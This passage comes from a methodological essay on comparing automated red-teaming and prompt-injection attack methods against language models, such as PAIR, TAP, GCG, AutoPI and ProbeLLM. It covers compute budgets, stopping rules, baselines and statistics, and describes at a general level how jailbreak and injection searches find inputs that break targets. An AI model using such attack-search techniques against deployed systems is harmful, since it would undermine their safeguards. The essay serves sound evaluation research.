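and the average cost per attempt is $c + T/n$. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training Climbing the Hill's generator would take about 78 GPU-hours on their hardware, or 280,800 GPU-seconds. They spread this over the 99,000 attempts it made on two benchmarks, which adds 2.8 GPU-seconds to each and raises the cost from 1.8 to about 4.7 (the inputs are rounded).

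The allowance of 41 attempts depends on that choice. If training counts as zero GPU-hours, the whole run of 100 attempts per scenario fits within the budget of 51 GPU-hours, and the ASR is 87.4%. If all 78 GPU-hours of training count towards this one benchmark, Climbing the Hill exceeds the budget before its first attempt. Spreading the training compute gives an ASR of 84.1%, but the equal-compute run includes only about 39,000 of the 99,000 attempts.

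PIMiner is the opposite case, with about 2 GPU-hours of preparation and expensive attempts. Setting the two totals equal gives

$$7{,}200 + 14.4n = 280{,}800 + 1.8n$$

so $n$ is about 21,700, or 23 attempts at each of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios. PIMiner costs less in total for smaller jobs and Climbing the Hill for larger ones.

Whether to count $T$ depends on who is making the comparison. A developer who downloads a trained generator should count only $c$. A developer who has to train one should count both $T$ and $c$, and so should a researcher who wants to know whether training is an efficient way to find failures. If many users share a generator, each could count a share of $T$, but nobody knows in advance how many users there will be or how long the generator will keep working. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a more robust target may require another stage of training, and the one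 stage they measured took 26 GPU-hours. The best a report can do is give $T$ and $c$ separately and let readers put in their own $n$.

The estimate of 78 GPU-hours is also a lower bound, since the released generator trained against paid frontier models at an unpublished cost. AutoPI's $T$ isn't really zero, because people compiled the taxonomy it works through, ranked the techniques by promise and wrote its starting injection. GPTFuzzer similarly starts from 25 human-written templates. Nobody has converted that work into GPU-hours.

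### Coverage from longer runs

The equal-cost budgets apply only to ASR. Damianakis and Psounis counted techniques over their longest runs, in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each made 100 attempts per scenario, instead of 32 and 41 respectively, and Full made its usual 529.

This doesn't affect Full's lead of 31 techniques to PIMiner's 22 and Climbing the Hill's 21. Extra attempts can't remove a technique already found, so at equal cost the rivals would have covered the same number or fewer. PIMiner's 22 techniques should be paired with its ASR of 65.4%, because its equal-cost ASR of 57.3% belongs to a run of a different length.

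The ranking of PIMiner and Climbing the Hill is less certain. Excluding training, PIMiner's longer run used about 159 GPU-hours and Climbing the Hill's run used about 47. PIMiner found one more technique but used more than three times the GPU-hours, so its lead is no evidence that it finds more variety for the same compute.

### Stopping at the first success

A method that needs only one success per goal saves money by stopping there. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently, and the cap is $K$ attempts. Attempt $j$ takes place only if the previous $j-1$ failed, which has probability $(1-p)^{j-1}$. Adding these up gives the expected number of attempts:

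$$\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

With a cap of 100, this comes to 10 attempts when $p = 0.1$ and 63 when $p = 0.01$, so two methods with the same cap can differ sixfold in how many attempts they make. The effect is smaller in AutoPI's runs. Seed-Exploit had a higher cap than Full (601 attempts versus 529) but made fewer attempts in total (229,000 versus 305,000) because it succeeded sooner. Climbing the Hill draws all its inputs in advance and made all 94,900 of its planned attempts.

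The same rule cuts the search short for a method that looks for many failure modes. Suppose a goal has three failure modes, which an attempt triggers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, never two at once. A search that stops at its first failure finds one mode, after about six attempts on average, while a search that runs for 100 attempts finds an average of 2.9.

AutoPI's coverage strategy also stopped at the first success, so which techniques get credit depends partly on the order in which it tries them, and it tries most kinds of obfuscation late. Damianakis and Psounis accept that their counts may understate what a longer sweep would cover. Their software can also keep going until the budget runs out, which would measure coverage better.

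An evaluator who can afford it should let every method use its full budget and record when each one first succeeds. The log then shows the ASR, the cost of the first success, and any modes found later. If that is too expensive, the evaluator should match total spending and let a method that stops early use the rest of its budget on more goals or fresh starts.

Average costs can also differ in whether they include failed attacks. *OpenRT* (2026), which describes a framework for running 37 attack methods, defines efficiency as the average cost of all attacks, while PAIR's published query averages leave out failures.

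### Curves over budget

Readers have different budgets, so a curve of results across budgets is more useful than a result at one budget. *GPT-Red* (2026) plots the attack success rate of OpenAI's red-teaming model against the number of calls to the target, alongside a baseline that makes the same number of independent attempts without learning from earlier ones. GPT-Red's advantage grows with the number of calls, so a test with only a few calls would have understated it.

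A curve can also show how many attempts a method needs to reach a given ASR. Feng and colleagues call the predicted number Budget@τ, where τ is the target success rate. In their model, the share of unreached goals after $N$ attempts is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so halving it takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts. Going from 80% to 90% ASR would take 5.7 times as many if $\alpha$ is 0.4, but only 2.4 times as many if it is 0.8. Two methods with similar ASRs on the first attempt can therefore need very different budgets to reach a higher ASR.

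The success rate used for the comparison has to be one that both methods reach. On another version of Tulu3, PAIR succeeded on 42% of goals after ten steps and GCG on 31%. Neither reached 50%, so the budget needed to reach it counts as infinite for both, which hides the difference between them.

Evaluators don't need a separate experiment for each point on the curve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, store $M$ attempts at every goal and compute the success rate for any smaller number $N$. If $k_b$ of the stored attempts at goal $b$ succeeded, and $B$ is the set of goals, then

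$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \left[ 1 - \frac{\binom{M-k_b}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}} \right]$$

By the same reasoning as for equal-sample coverage, the fraction is the probability that $N$ attempts picked at random from the $M$ stored attempts are all failures. When fewer than $N$ of the stored attempts failed, every selection includes a success, so the bracket equals 1.

With ten stored attempts and two successes, for example, the probability of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the formula for repeated attempts gives 67%. The exact estimator is right on average if the attempts are independent, but the shortcut is biased downwards, noticeably when $M$ is small.

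Zhang and colleagues stress that the stored attempts must be different attempts, which they learned from their own mistake. In one part of their experiment, the input was fixed and the target ran at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed. The 100 responses to each request were therefore essentially one response repeated, apart from small numerical effects of batching requests. The formula still produced a number, but it didn't measure what an attacker would gain from 100 tries. The researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 and ran everything again.

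They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal and dividing by the number of attempts. In their main results, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio is worth investigating but doesn't always mean a mistake, because a filter that blocks every request with the same refusal also produces identical responses.

The estimator is also unsuitable for PAIR, ProbeLLM and other methods that learn from earlier attempts. Their fiftieth attempt depends on the first 49, so five attempts picked at random from a long run don't resemble a run of five. For these methods, the evaluator should keep the attempts in order, record whether a success had occurred by attempt $N$, and average over several complete runs. Stopping a run at its first success doesn't affect the resulting curve, but it would invalidate the estimate from stored attempts, which is calculated from how many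 of the $M$ attempts succeeded.

Coverage should also be plotted as a curve, showing the number of failure modes found so far against the same budget. If the log records the calls, input and output tokens, time and verdict for each attempt, readers can redraw both curves in whichever unit is scarcest for them, using their own prices.

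## Which settings should be the same for every method, and which should differ?

Every method should be tested with the same target version, decoding settings, starting questions, access to the target and final judge, because these define the test. Each method should keep its own search and stopping rules, since changing them would make it a different method. Evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether methods should also share a generator, a judge to guide the search, and a way of adapting to new tasks.

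### Settings that define the test

"Target" here means everything that affects the answers, including the exact model version, system prompt, filters, temperature and length limit. A single such detail can change the results. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reran part of an evaluation of MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. MemLock's developers had lowered a memory limit for one test program without mentioning it in their paper, and MemLock found the reported crashes only with the lower limit.

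Every method needs the same starting point, but testing only one may not be enough, because the result can depend on which one is chosen. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, compared the fuzzer AFL with its descendant AFLFast. In one program, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes and AFL found 448 when both started from an empty file, but the medians were 24 and 23 when both started from a small valid file. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with several sets of starting questions. PAIR needs a goal, AutoDetect a task description and ProbeLLM a set of questions, but they can write all three from one list of topics.

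A method's access is what it may see and change. In the AutoPI comparison, Damianakis and Psounis let the attacker see the user's request, the agent's tool calls and its visible replies, but not its system prompt or hidden reasoning. GCG needs the target's gradients, which aren't available for hosted models. If GCG beats PAIR, which doesn't use them, some of its lead may come from that extra access.

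The same final judge should score every method's output, and ideally no method should have access to its verdicts during the search. AutoPI does have access, because the benchmark's program reports after each attempt whether the injection worked. This does little harm if the program is accurate. But if the final judge is a language model, a search that uses its verdicts can learn to exploit its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge to guide the search where possible, and disclosing any overlap.

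### Settings open to argument

A stronger generator writes better test inputs under any search rule, so using the same generator for every method helps isolate the effect of the search. Huang and colleagues did this when they compared ProbeLLM with PAIR and AutoDetect. But some methods depend on a particular generator. For example, replacing Climbing the Hill's trained generator would remove what is being tested. Someone choosing a tool should run each method with its own generator, while someone studying search algorithms should use one generator for all of them. The choice doesn't matter if both setups rank the methods in the same order.

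Using the same guiding judge for every method stops one from winning merely because it gets more accurate feedback. But a method's objective is often built into that feedback. PAIR's verdict on one goal and AutoDetect's ten-point score reward different things, and forcing both methods to use one score would erase a difference the evaluator wants to study. A reasonable compromise is to use the same underlying model as the guiding judge but keep each method's instructions and scale.

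Adaptation is harder to settle. Methods built for different tasks can't produce comparable numbers until at least one is adapted to a new task. But each method's developers tuned it for its original task, and an adapted version is partly the work of whoever adapted it. An evaluator can check the adapted code by first running it on the original task. If it falls well short of the published result there, a poor result on the new task is weak evidence about the method.

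### How a baseline becomes weak

Porting can weaken a baseline even when the code runs correctly. PAIR's instructions to its generator are about overcoming refusals, so they are little help when the target answers willingly and the aim is to elicit a wrong answer. Someone has to write new instructions, and the result depends partly on how good those instructions are.

Lack of tuning can reverse a ranking, as an example from model training shows. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained reference models for comparing datasets. To check their tuned training recipe, they compared their models' average scores on 11 tests with those of existing models of the same size, which had been trained on slightly more data from the same two datasets.

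| Training data | Existing models | Tuned recipe |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.541 | 0.567 |

FineWeb-Edu is a better dataset than C4 under both recipes, but C4 would look better if it were tested with the tuned recipe and FineWeb-Edu with the older one.

The third way to weaken a baseline is to cut its search short. When Maple and colleagues ran PAIR against Mistral-7B, its average ASR over three instruction templates was 20% after one round, 40% after two and 59% after three. Nguyen and colleagues allowed PAIR at most nine responses per goal, compared with 90 in the original experiments, and say they did not aim to reproduce published scores. A short search can also make the worse method look better. In one of Klees and colleagues' tests, AFLFast had found a median of four crashes after six hours and AFL none, but after 24 hours the medians were 8 for AFLFast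 and 14 for AFL. Both differences were statistically significant.

To show how far a reported ASR depends on the chosen configuration, Maple and colleagues propose the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

The measure is 0 if every configuration does equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best ASR is 69% and the mean is 39.7%, so the measure is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.42. Most of that comes from including the shorter searches. Among the three-round configurations alone, the mean is 59% and the measure falls to 0.14. A second attack, bijection learning, had a best ASR of 81% on the same target but a mean of 15.9% over 36 configurations, so its measure is 0.80.

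A method's mean result across configurations depends on which ones the evaluator includes, since adding settings that nobody would use lowers the mean. The mean is most informative when the evaluator fixes the list in advance and gives every configuration the same budget. For the main comparison, the evaluator should try the same number of configurations for each method and choose the best one using goals kept out of the final test, so that the choice doesn't inflate the result.

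### Weak baselines in other fields

The most thorough count of weak baselines comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat the standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. These articles broke at least one of two rules:

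- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate.
- Compare with a method that is efficient for the problem in question.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One claimed speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7 times. Another machine-learning solver, reported as 12 times faster, was at least 35 times slower. The ten were mostly highly cited articles rather than a random sample, so these results don't estimate how often the standard method would win across the field. The 79% rests partly on the reviewers' own judgement of which solvers are efficient, although they passed an article whenever they were unsure.

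Similar problems occur in language-model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a 2025 attempt by Chandak and colleagues to replicate seven papers on improving models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. The replication did not find the claimed gains, because the papers had given the original models much lower scores than earlier reports had. Schloegel and colleagues found that 20% of 150 fuzzing papers left out at least one relevant leading method. Eight papers divided computing resources unfairly, and in four of these the new fuzzer had preparation time that did not count towards its budget.

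A comparison can be unfair without anyone being dishonest, because researchers know their own method best and have more reason to fix its problems than a rival's. McGreivy and Hakim therefore ask authors to explain in a separate passage how they chose their baselines and why the comparison is fair.

### A crossed design

When two methods have different objectives, an evaluator can run each as published and again in a version adapted to the other's objective, then score all four versions on every measure. Suppose method A aims to reach as many of 50 goals as possible, method B aims to find many failure modes, and all four versions have equal budgets. The invented results are as follows.

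| Version | Goals reached | Failure modes found |
|---|---|---|
| A as published | 40 | 6 |
| A adapted to find failure modes | 33 | 14 |
| B as published | 22 | 15 |
| B adapted to reach goals | 31 | 8 |

As published, B finds nine more failure modes than A. When both look for failure modes, B's lead shrinks to one, so nearly all of it came from the objective. A reaches 18 more goals than B as published, and nine more when both pursue goals. The half of A's lead that remains may reflect a better search.

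An adapted method's good results are more informative than its bad ones. If adapted A nearly matches B, A's search can find varied failures. If it does badly, the search may be unsuitable or the adaptation may be poor, and readers can't tell which from the table. Some methods can't be adapted without replacing most of their parts.

Two simple baselines help show what the methods add. A resampling baseline sends the starting questions to the target unchanged, with the same decoding settings and number of responses as the other methods, to measure how much of a method's success comes from having many chances. A random-search baseline has the generator write new inputs without access to any verdicts, to measure how much comes from the generator alone.

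A search without feedback can compete with one that uses it. Klees and colleagues also ran AFL with its feedback turned off. Starting from an empty file on the video program FFmpeg, AFL without feedback found no crashes, while ordinary AFL found a median of 382.5. Starting from one valid video, AFL without feedback found 5,000 crashes and ordinary AFL found 102. These are counts of crashes rather than bugs, and in a separate check on another program, 57,142 supposedly distinct crashes came from only nine bugs. Still, without this baseline, an evaluator would have missed that feedback reduced the crash count when the search started from a valid video.

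### Swapping only the objective

A crossed design compares whole methods, which differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of the objective, an evaluator can keep the search procedure the same and change only the score that guides it. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) did this with TAP and PAIR in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*.

At each of three levels of TAP's tree, the generator writes two new versions of every surviving candidate input, and TAP keeps three candidates based on a score. Normally the score is a judge's rating. Kapoor and colleagues replaced it with an estimate of the probability that the target would give a harmful response, including responses it had not given. They calculated this from the target's probabilities for its next eight tokens. They kept the generator and the shape of the tree the same.

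The table shows the share of 120 runs in which at least one final candidate succeeded. The last column counts a pair of runs as a success if either search succeeded.

| Target | Guided by the judge | Guided by the probability | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 74.2% |

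The new score did better on three targets and worse on one. Since the rest of the search was the same, these gaps can only come from the change of score or from chance. Both versions of the search had the same number of attempts but not the same access or compute, because the new score requires the target's token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide, and extra computing for every candidate.

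The effect of changing the objective also depended on the search method. With PAIR, the new score went from nine points ahead to two points behind on the DeepSeek model, and from three points behind to ten behind on Mistral-7B. Swapping the objective within one search method therefore shows its effect in that method, but may not predict its effect in others.

The rule that picks which input a method returns should also be the same for every method. For TAP on the DeepSeek model, 31.7% of runs returned a successful input when the new score also made that choice, compared with 73.3% when the judge chose from the same candidates. The judge had an advantage because its verdict also determined success.

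Kapoor and colleagues conclude from the "either" column that searches guided by the two scores find partly different failures. But running both searches takes twice as many attempts, and a second run of the same search would also have found some new failures. They did not include two runs guided by the same score, which would have controlled for the extra attempts.

Neither score rewards variety, so this experiment doesn't measure the trade-off between success and coverage. An evaluator could measure it by keeping TAP's tree and scoring candidates higher for failures unlike those already found. That would be a cleaner test than ASPIRE's comparison of Explore and Exploit, which differ in more than their objectives.

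### Repeated runs and paired goals

Fuzzing researchers learned from experience that they need repeated runs. Klees and colleagues found problems in all 32 evaluations they surveyed, and 17 of the papers didn't report the number of runs. In their own tests on one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashes and a single AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. On another program, medians of 39 and 51 were not significantly different even with 30 runs each.

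Researchers were slow to adopt this advice. Of the 150 later papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Some of the tests that researchers did use had too few runs to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. With three runs of each method, the six ranks can be divided between the two methods in 20 ways, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs.

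Comparing methods on the same goals makes better use of each run. On the DeepSeek model, both versions of TAP succeeded in 67 of the 120 pairs and both failed in 22. Only the judge-guided version succeeded in 10, and only the probability-guided version in 21. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of pairs in which only one version succeeded, and $n$ is the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is

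$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

This gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.0 if an evaluator ignores the pairing. The gap is 9.2 points, about twice its standard error, and an exact test on the 31 disagreements gives a p-value of 0.07, so the lead is suggestive at most. That p-value may be too low, because the experiment used four random seeds, so several pairs probably share a goal and are not independent.

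The evaluator can allow for shared goals by drawing goals at random with replacement, keeping all the runs on each goal together, and recalculating the gap. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the gaps is an approximate uncertainty interval. For coverage, the evaluator should resample complete runs instead, because the number of failure modes found is counted over a whole run.

### An example protocol

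The table sets out a possible comparison of PAIR and ProbeLLM on school arithmetic. The particular numbers are illustrative.

| Setting | Treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | shared | one dated version, same system prompt, temperature 0.7, at most 1,000 tokens per answer |
| Starting questions | shared | 50 topics, each with a goal and a question; three sets of questions |
| Access | shared | the text of the target's answers |
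| Final judge | shared | a program that checks reference answers; a person reviews 200 verdicts per method |
| Search and stopping rules | native | as published; unused calls go to fresh starts |
| Generator | both ways | each method's own, then one model for both |
| Guiding judge | partly shared | same model, each method's own instructions and scale |
| Adaptation | equal effort | ten trial configurations per method, on 20 other topics |
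| Objectives | crossed | each method pursues its own objective, then the other's |
| Baselines | added | repeated starting questions; new questions written without feedback |
| Budget | shared | 2,000 target calls per run, with tokens and time logged |
| Repetition | shared | ten complete runs per version and question set |
| Scores | shared | ASR, error rate and equal-sample coverage for every run, with 95% intervals |

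Combining two methods, two objectives and two generators gives eight versions, and the baselines bring the total to ten. Running each of the ten on three question sets, ten times per set, takes 600,000 target calls. An evaluator who can't make that many calls could drop the shared-generator versions, which saves 240,000 calls and keeps all ten runs of everything else.

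## How well matched was ProbeLLM's comparison with PAIR and AutoDetect?

The comparison matched the target model and the generator but little else. Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM, PAIR and AutoDetect against Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5.2 as the generator, and ProbeLLM had the highest error rate on all five datasets. The methods differed in their starting questions, budgets, stopping rules and scoring scales. The paper also doesn't report how many failure modes PAIR and AutoDetect found.

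| Dataset | ProbeLLM, error rate | AutoDetect, error rate | PAIR, error rate | PAIR, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75% | 45% | 35% | 99.06% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 90% | 46% | 38% | 94.85% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 86% | 67% | 46% | 94.87% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71% | 38% | 44% | 89.50% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78% | 56% | 40% | 93.86% |

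ProbeLLM leads AutoDetect by 19 to 44 percentage points and PAIR by 27 to 52. The paper gives one figure per method and dataset and does not report how much results vary between runs. If ProbeLLM's 100 questions per dataset were independent, its error rates would have standard errors of 3 to 5 points. Questions within one search are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to chance.

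### How PAIR can score 99% and 35% at once

Suppose PAIR starts with a question that the target answers correctly. It rewrites the question and gets another correct answer, then rewrites it again and gets a wrong one. The run succeeded, so its ASR is 100%, but the target failed on only one question in three, so the error rate is 33%. If every run went this way, PAIR's ASR and error rate would almost exactly match those reported for HellaSwag.

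When a search stops at its first failure, each successful run contains exactly one failure, so

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{ASR}}{\text{average number of questions per run}}$$

On this reading, PAIR used an average of 2.8 questions per run on HellaSwag and 2.0 on SuperGLUE. Huang and colleagues take the gap between PAIR's ASR and its error rate as a sign that high attack success doesn't necessarily mean stronger failure discovery. The conclusion is reasonable, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because any search that stops at its first failure and averages more than one question per run will have an error rate below its ASR.

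The paper defines its error rate in the usual way, over all generated questions, but it neither defines the ASR nor gives its denominator. If the denominator were the 200 trials that PAIR ran, every ASR would be a multiple of 0.5%, but only the SuperGLUE figure is. If each trial instead included ten questions per dataset, for 2,000 in all, every ASR would be a multiple of 0.05%, but the figures for HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA are not.

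The HellaSwag figure is consistent with 105 successes out of 106, and the TruthfulQA figure with 107 out of 114. The calculation may have left out some runs. This could matter a great deal, because 105 successes in 200 trials would be an ASR of only 52.5%.

### Which stopping rule did PAIR use?

In the ProbeLLM paper's description of PAIR, a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the generator keeps writing new questions until the target scores at least 5 or the generator has made three refinements. The original rule of Chao and colleagues does the reverse and stops when an attack succeeds. The version described for this comparison would stop as soon as the target answered well, which is when PAIR is supposed to start refining, and would keep rewriting questions that the target already got wrong.

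The reported figures don't fit that description if ASR means the share of runs with at least one failure. Under the described rule, a run can contain only one acceptable answer, because that answer ends it. The error rate is therefore lowest when every successful run consists of one failure and one acceptable answer, and every other run consists of one acceptable answer. If $a$ is the ASR, the lowest possible error rate is

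$$\frac{a}{1+a}$$

For the reported ASRs, this limit is between 47% and 50%, but PAIR's error rates were between 35% and 46%. The limit applies whether or not the starting question counts, provided that both rates treat it the same way. The original rule is consistent with the results, because 2.0 to 2.8 questions per run is well below its maximum of four. Most likely, the experiment used the original rule and the paper describes it backwards.

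The described rule would also fit the figures if "success" meant that the target had reached a score of 5, which a program might record as the successful end of a run. The ASR would then measure how often the target recovered, almost the opposite of what its name suggests. The baseline code would show whether this reading is correct, but the package listing that Huang and colleagues published with ProbeLLM includes no module for PAIR or AutoDetect.

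### The settings side by side

| Setting | ProbeLLM | PAIR | AutoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 100 simulations per dataset | 200 trials, up to three refinements | 200 trials, up to three rounds |
| Starting questions | seed questions that the target got wrong | 10 sampled from each dataset | 5 sampled from each dataset |
| Judge's scale | correct or incorrect | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Counts as a low score | incorrect | below 5 | below 3 |
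| Information carried forward | the whole search tree | the previous question, answer and score | topics drawn from low-scoring answers |

Sharing a generator was a good decision because the generator alone can change the error rate a lot. When Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error rate was 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator and 56% with Llama-3.3-70B.

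The three methods did not have the same tools, however. ProbeLLM's generator could search the web and run Python code, and the descriptions of PAIR and AutoDetect mention neither. Huang and colleagues found that questions written with these tools exposed failures more effectively than simple rewording did. Someone choosing a method can reasonably credit ProbeLLM for the tools, since they are part of it, but some of its lead may come from them rather than from the tree search.

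The budgets are hard to compare because the paper doesn't make clear what one trial contains. PAIR made at least 10,000 attempts across the five datasets if every trial began with all 50 sampled questions, but between 200 and 800 if each trial began with one. AutoDetect's 25 starting questions per trial would give at least 5,000 attempts. ProbeLLM ran 500 simulations in total, so it may have made far fewer attempts than either.

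How long each search can build on its earlier results probably matters more than the number of trials, because the error rate is an average over questions and more trials don't raise it by themselves. ProbeLLM's hundredth question on a dataset can build on the previous 99, while PAIR starts a new run after at most four. In ProbeLLM's own tests, deeper searches had higher error rates on four of the five datasets, so the short runs may have lowered the error rates for PAIR and AutoDetect.

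The comparison also left out parts of AutoDetect's design. The original builds a taxonomy and makes ten search steps on each test point, whereas the adapted version starts from benchmark questions, derives topics from the low-scoring ones and writes three questions on each topic. Even so, the adapted version's results are not obviously poor. Its error rate on MBPP was 46%, compared with the 42% that Cheng and colleagues reported on coding for the slightly older Llama-3-8B. This is only a rough check, because the tasks differ and its generator, GPT-5.2, is much stronger than the GPT-4 model in the original.

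There is more reason to doubt the adapted PAIR. When Cheng and colleagues adapted PAIR to ordinary tasks, it reached 95% on mathematics and 83% on coding against Llama-2-7B, while AutoDetect reached 96% and 92%. PAIR was ahead on instruction-following. In the ProbeLLM comparison, PAIR trails AutoDetect on four of five datasets, including by 21 points on MMLU. Llama-2-7B is a weaker target, which could explain why PAIR's rates were higher in the earlier study, but less readily explains why they were closer to AutoDetect's.

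The judges may also have used different standards. An incomplete answer could score 5 out of 10 and pass under PAIR's threshold, but count as incorrect under ProbeLLM's binary verdict. The paper doesn't say whether one judge rescored every answer before Huang and colleagues calculated the error rates.

### What the error rate rewards

The error rate is close to the signal that guides ProbeLLM's own search. *Core Concepts*, in the software's documentation, explains that the search favours branches with high error rates. ProbeLLM can therefore return many times to a question that produces failures, while PAIR under its original rule leaves it after one failure. Variants that fail for the same reason raise ProbeLLM's error rate without covering more failure modes.

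ProbeLLM also starts with an advantage, because it tests the target on seed questions until it has collected a set number of failures, then grows its search tree from those. PAIR and AutoDetect start from sampled benchmark questions, many of which the target can presumably answer. If their error rates include these questions, the rates will be lower than for the generated questions alone.

Cheng and colleagues' original AutoDetect results show how large this effect can be. With Llama-2-7B as the target, the error rates over all questions were 43% for instruction-following, 89% for mathematics and 75% for coding. For the iterative search alone, without the seed questions, the rates were 57%, 96% and 92%.

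For PAIR on MMLU, an ASR of 94.87% and an error rate of 46% similarly imply about 2.06 questions per run under the original stopping rule. If this includes the starting question, PAIR generated about 1.06 questions per run. If the target got 30% of the starting questions wrong, the other successes, about 65% of runs, would have come from generated questions, and PAIR's error rate on those would be about 61%. If the target answered every starting question correctly, the rate would be 89%, slightly above ProbeLLM's 86%. An 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to do that well on MMLU, but the size of ProbeLLM's lead could still depend heavily on whether PAIR's error rate includes the starting questions.

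Poor questions are a less likely explanation for ProbeLLM's lead. Five people checked samples of its questions and judged about 94% answerable, 96% unambiguous and 94% correctly paired with a reference answer, all higher than for the other methods. Faulty questions usually inflate an error rate, because the target model may be marked wrong for a good answer. More faulty questions in the PAIR and AutoDetect runs would therefore tend to make ProbeLLM's lead look smaller than it was.

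### Noise rates and cluster sizes

Huang and colleagues also compared how the failures from each method clustered under HDBSCAN, the algorithm that ProbeLLM uses to group its own failures.

| Method | Noise rate | Standard deviation of cluster size | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | 37.0% | 4.2 | 19 |
| AutoDetect | 60.9% | 13.2 | not reported |
| PAIR | 77.2% | 22.9 | not reported |

The noise rate is the share of discovered cases that the algorithm doesn't assign to any cluster. The standard deviation is low when the clusters are similar in size. Huang and colleagues treat low values of both as signs of cleaner discoveries and more balanced failure modes.

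A low noise rate doesn't necessarily mean better coverage. If a method finds one failure and then produces nine close variants, all ten may form a dense cluster, giving a noise rate of 0%. If another method finds ten failures with unrelated causes, the clustering algorithm may label them all as noise, giving a rate of 100%, even though this method found ten times as many failure modes. ProbeLLM's local search is designed to produce close variants, which tends to lower its noise rate. PAIR's high rate may mean that its failures are spurious, or that it found only one of each kind.

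The number of failures affects both the noise rate and the standard deviation of cluster sizes. If the algorithm requires at least six failures for a cluster, a mode with three failures will count as noise, but it may become a cluster if the search runs for twice as long. Longer searches therefore tend to have lower noise rates, and they also tend to have larger standard deviations. Clusters of 4, 6 and 8 failures have a standard deviation of 1.6, while clusters of 40, 60 and 80 have one of 16.3, although their relative sizes are the same. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean cluster size would correct for this. The result is 0.33 for ProbeLLM, whose clusters average 12.6 failures, but the paper doesn't give the mean size for the other two methods.

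PAIR did worst on both measures, and sample size alone doesn't easily explain that. A small sample would help to explain the noise but not the large standard deviation, and a large sample would do the reverse. PAIR's failures may really have consisted of a few big groups and many isolated cases. But uneven clusters aren't always a fault in the search. If a target has one very common weakness and several rare ones, an accurate sample of its failures will be uneven too.

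There is some evidence that ProbeLLM's clusters are meaningful. When Huang and colleagues showed people four failures from one cluster and one from another, the participants picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, they may sometimes have recognised a different topic rather than a different cause.

The clusters were also fairly stable when the researchers tried 25 combinations of settings for the algorithm. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination, they measured how often the pair did so across all 25. The averages for four targets ranged from 55% to 82%. At 55%, a typical pair was separated or classed as noise under almost half the combinations, so the exact number of clusters is less reliable than the broad groups. The paper reports this check only for ProbeLLM's failures.

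### A broader claim and how to test it

With GPT-5.2 as the generator, Llama-3.1-8B got a larger share of ProbeLLM's questions wrong than of those from the adapted versions of PAIR and AutoDetect on all five datasets. These results don't show that ProbeLLM found more failure modes than either method, or that its search would still do better if all three had the same starting questions, tools and budgets. Huang and colleagues published enough of their settings for readers to see these limits, and they describe the comparison as a reference rather than a ranking.

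Huang and colleagues recorded the questions and answers from both baselines, so someone with the logs could test part of the broader claim without querying the target again. The test would be to pool equal numbers of failures from all three methods and count the clusters that each method reached. Huang and colleagues did almost exactly this to compare ProbeLLM with existing benchmarks, and found that many clusters contained only ProbeLLM's failures.

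Reanalysing the logs can't correct for the differences in settings, so a fuller test would need new runs. Each method could get the same starting questions and 500 calls to the target, including any spent finding initial failures. PAIR would use its original stopping rule and spend leftover calls on new starting questions, and AutoDetect would use its taxonomy again. The evaluator would give every generator the same tools and have one judge score all the answers. They would then compare clusters at equal numbers of failures and ask people to check whether the failures in each cluster share a cause.

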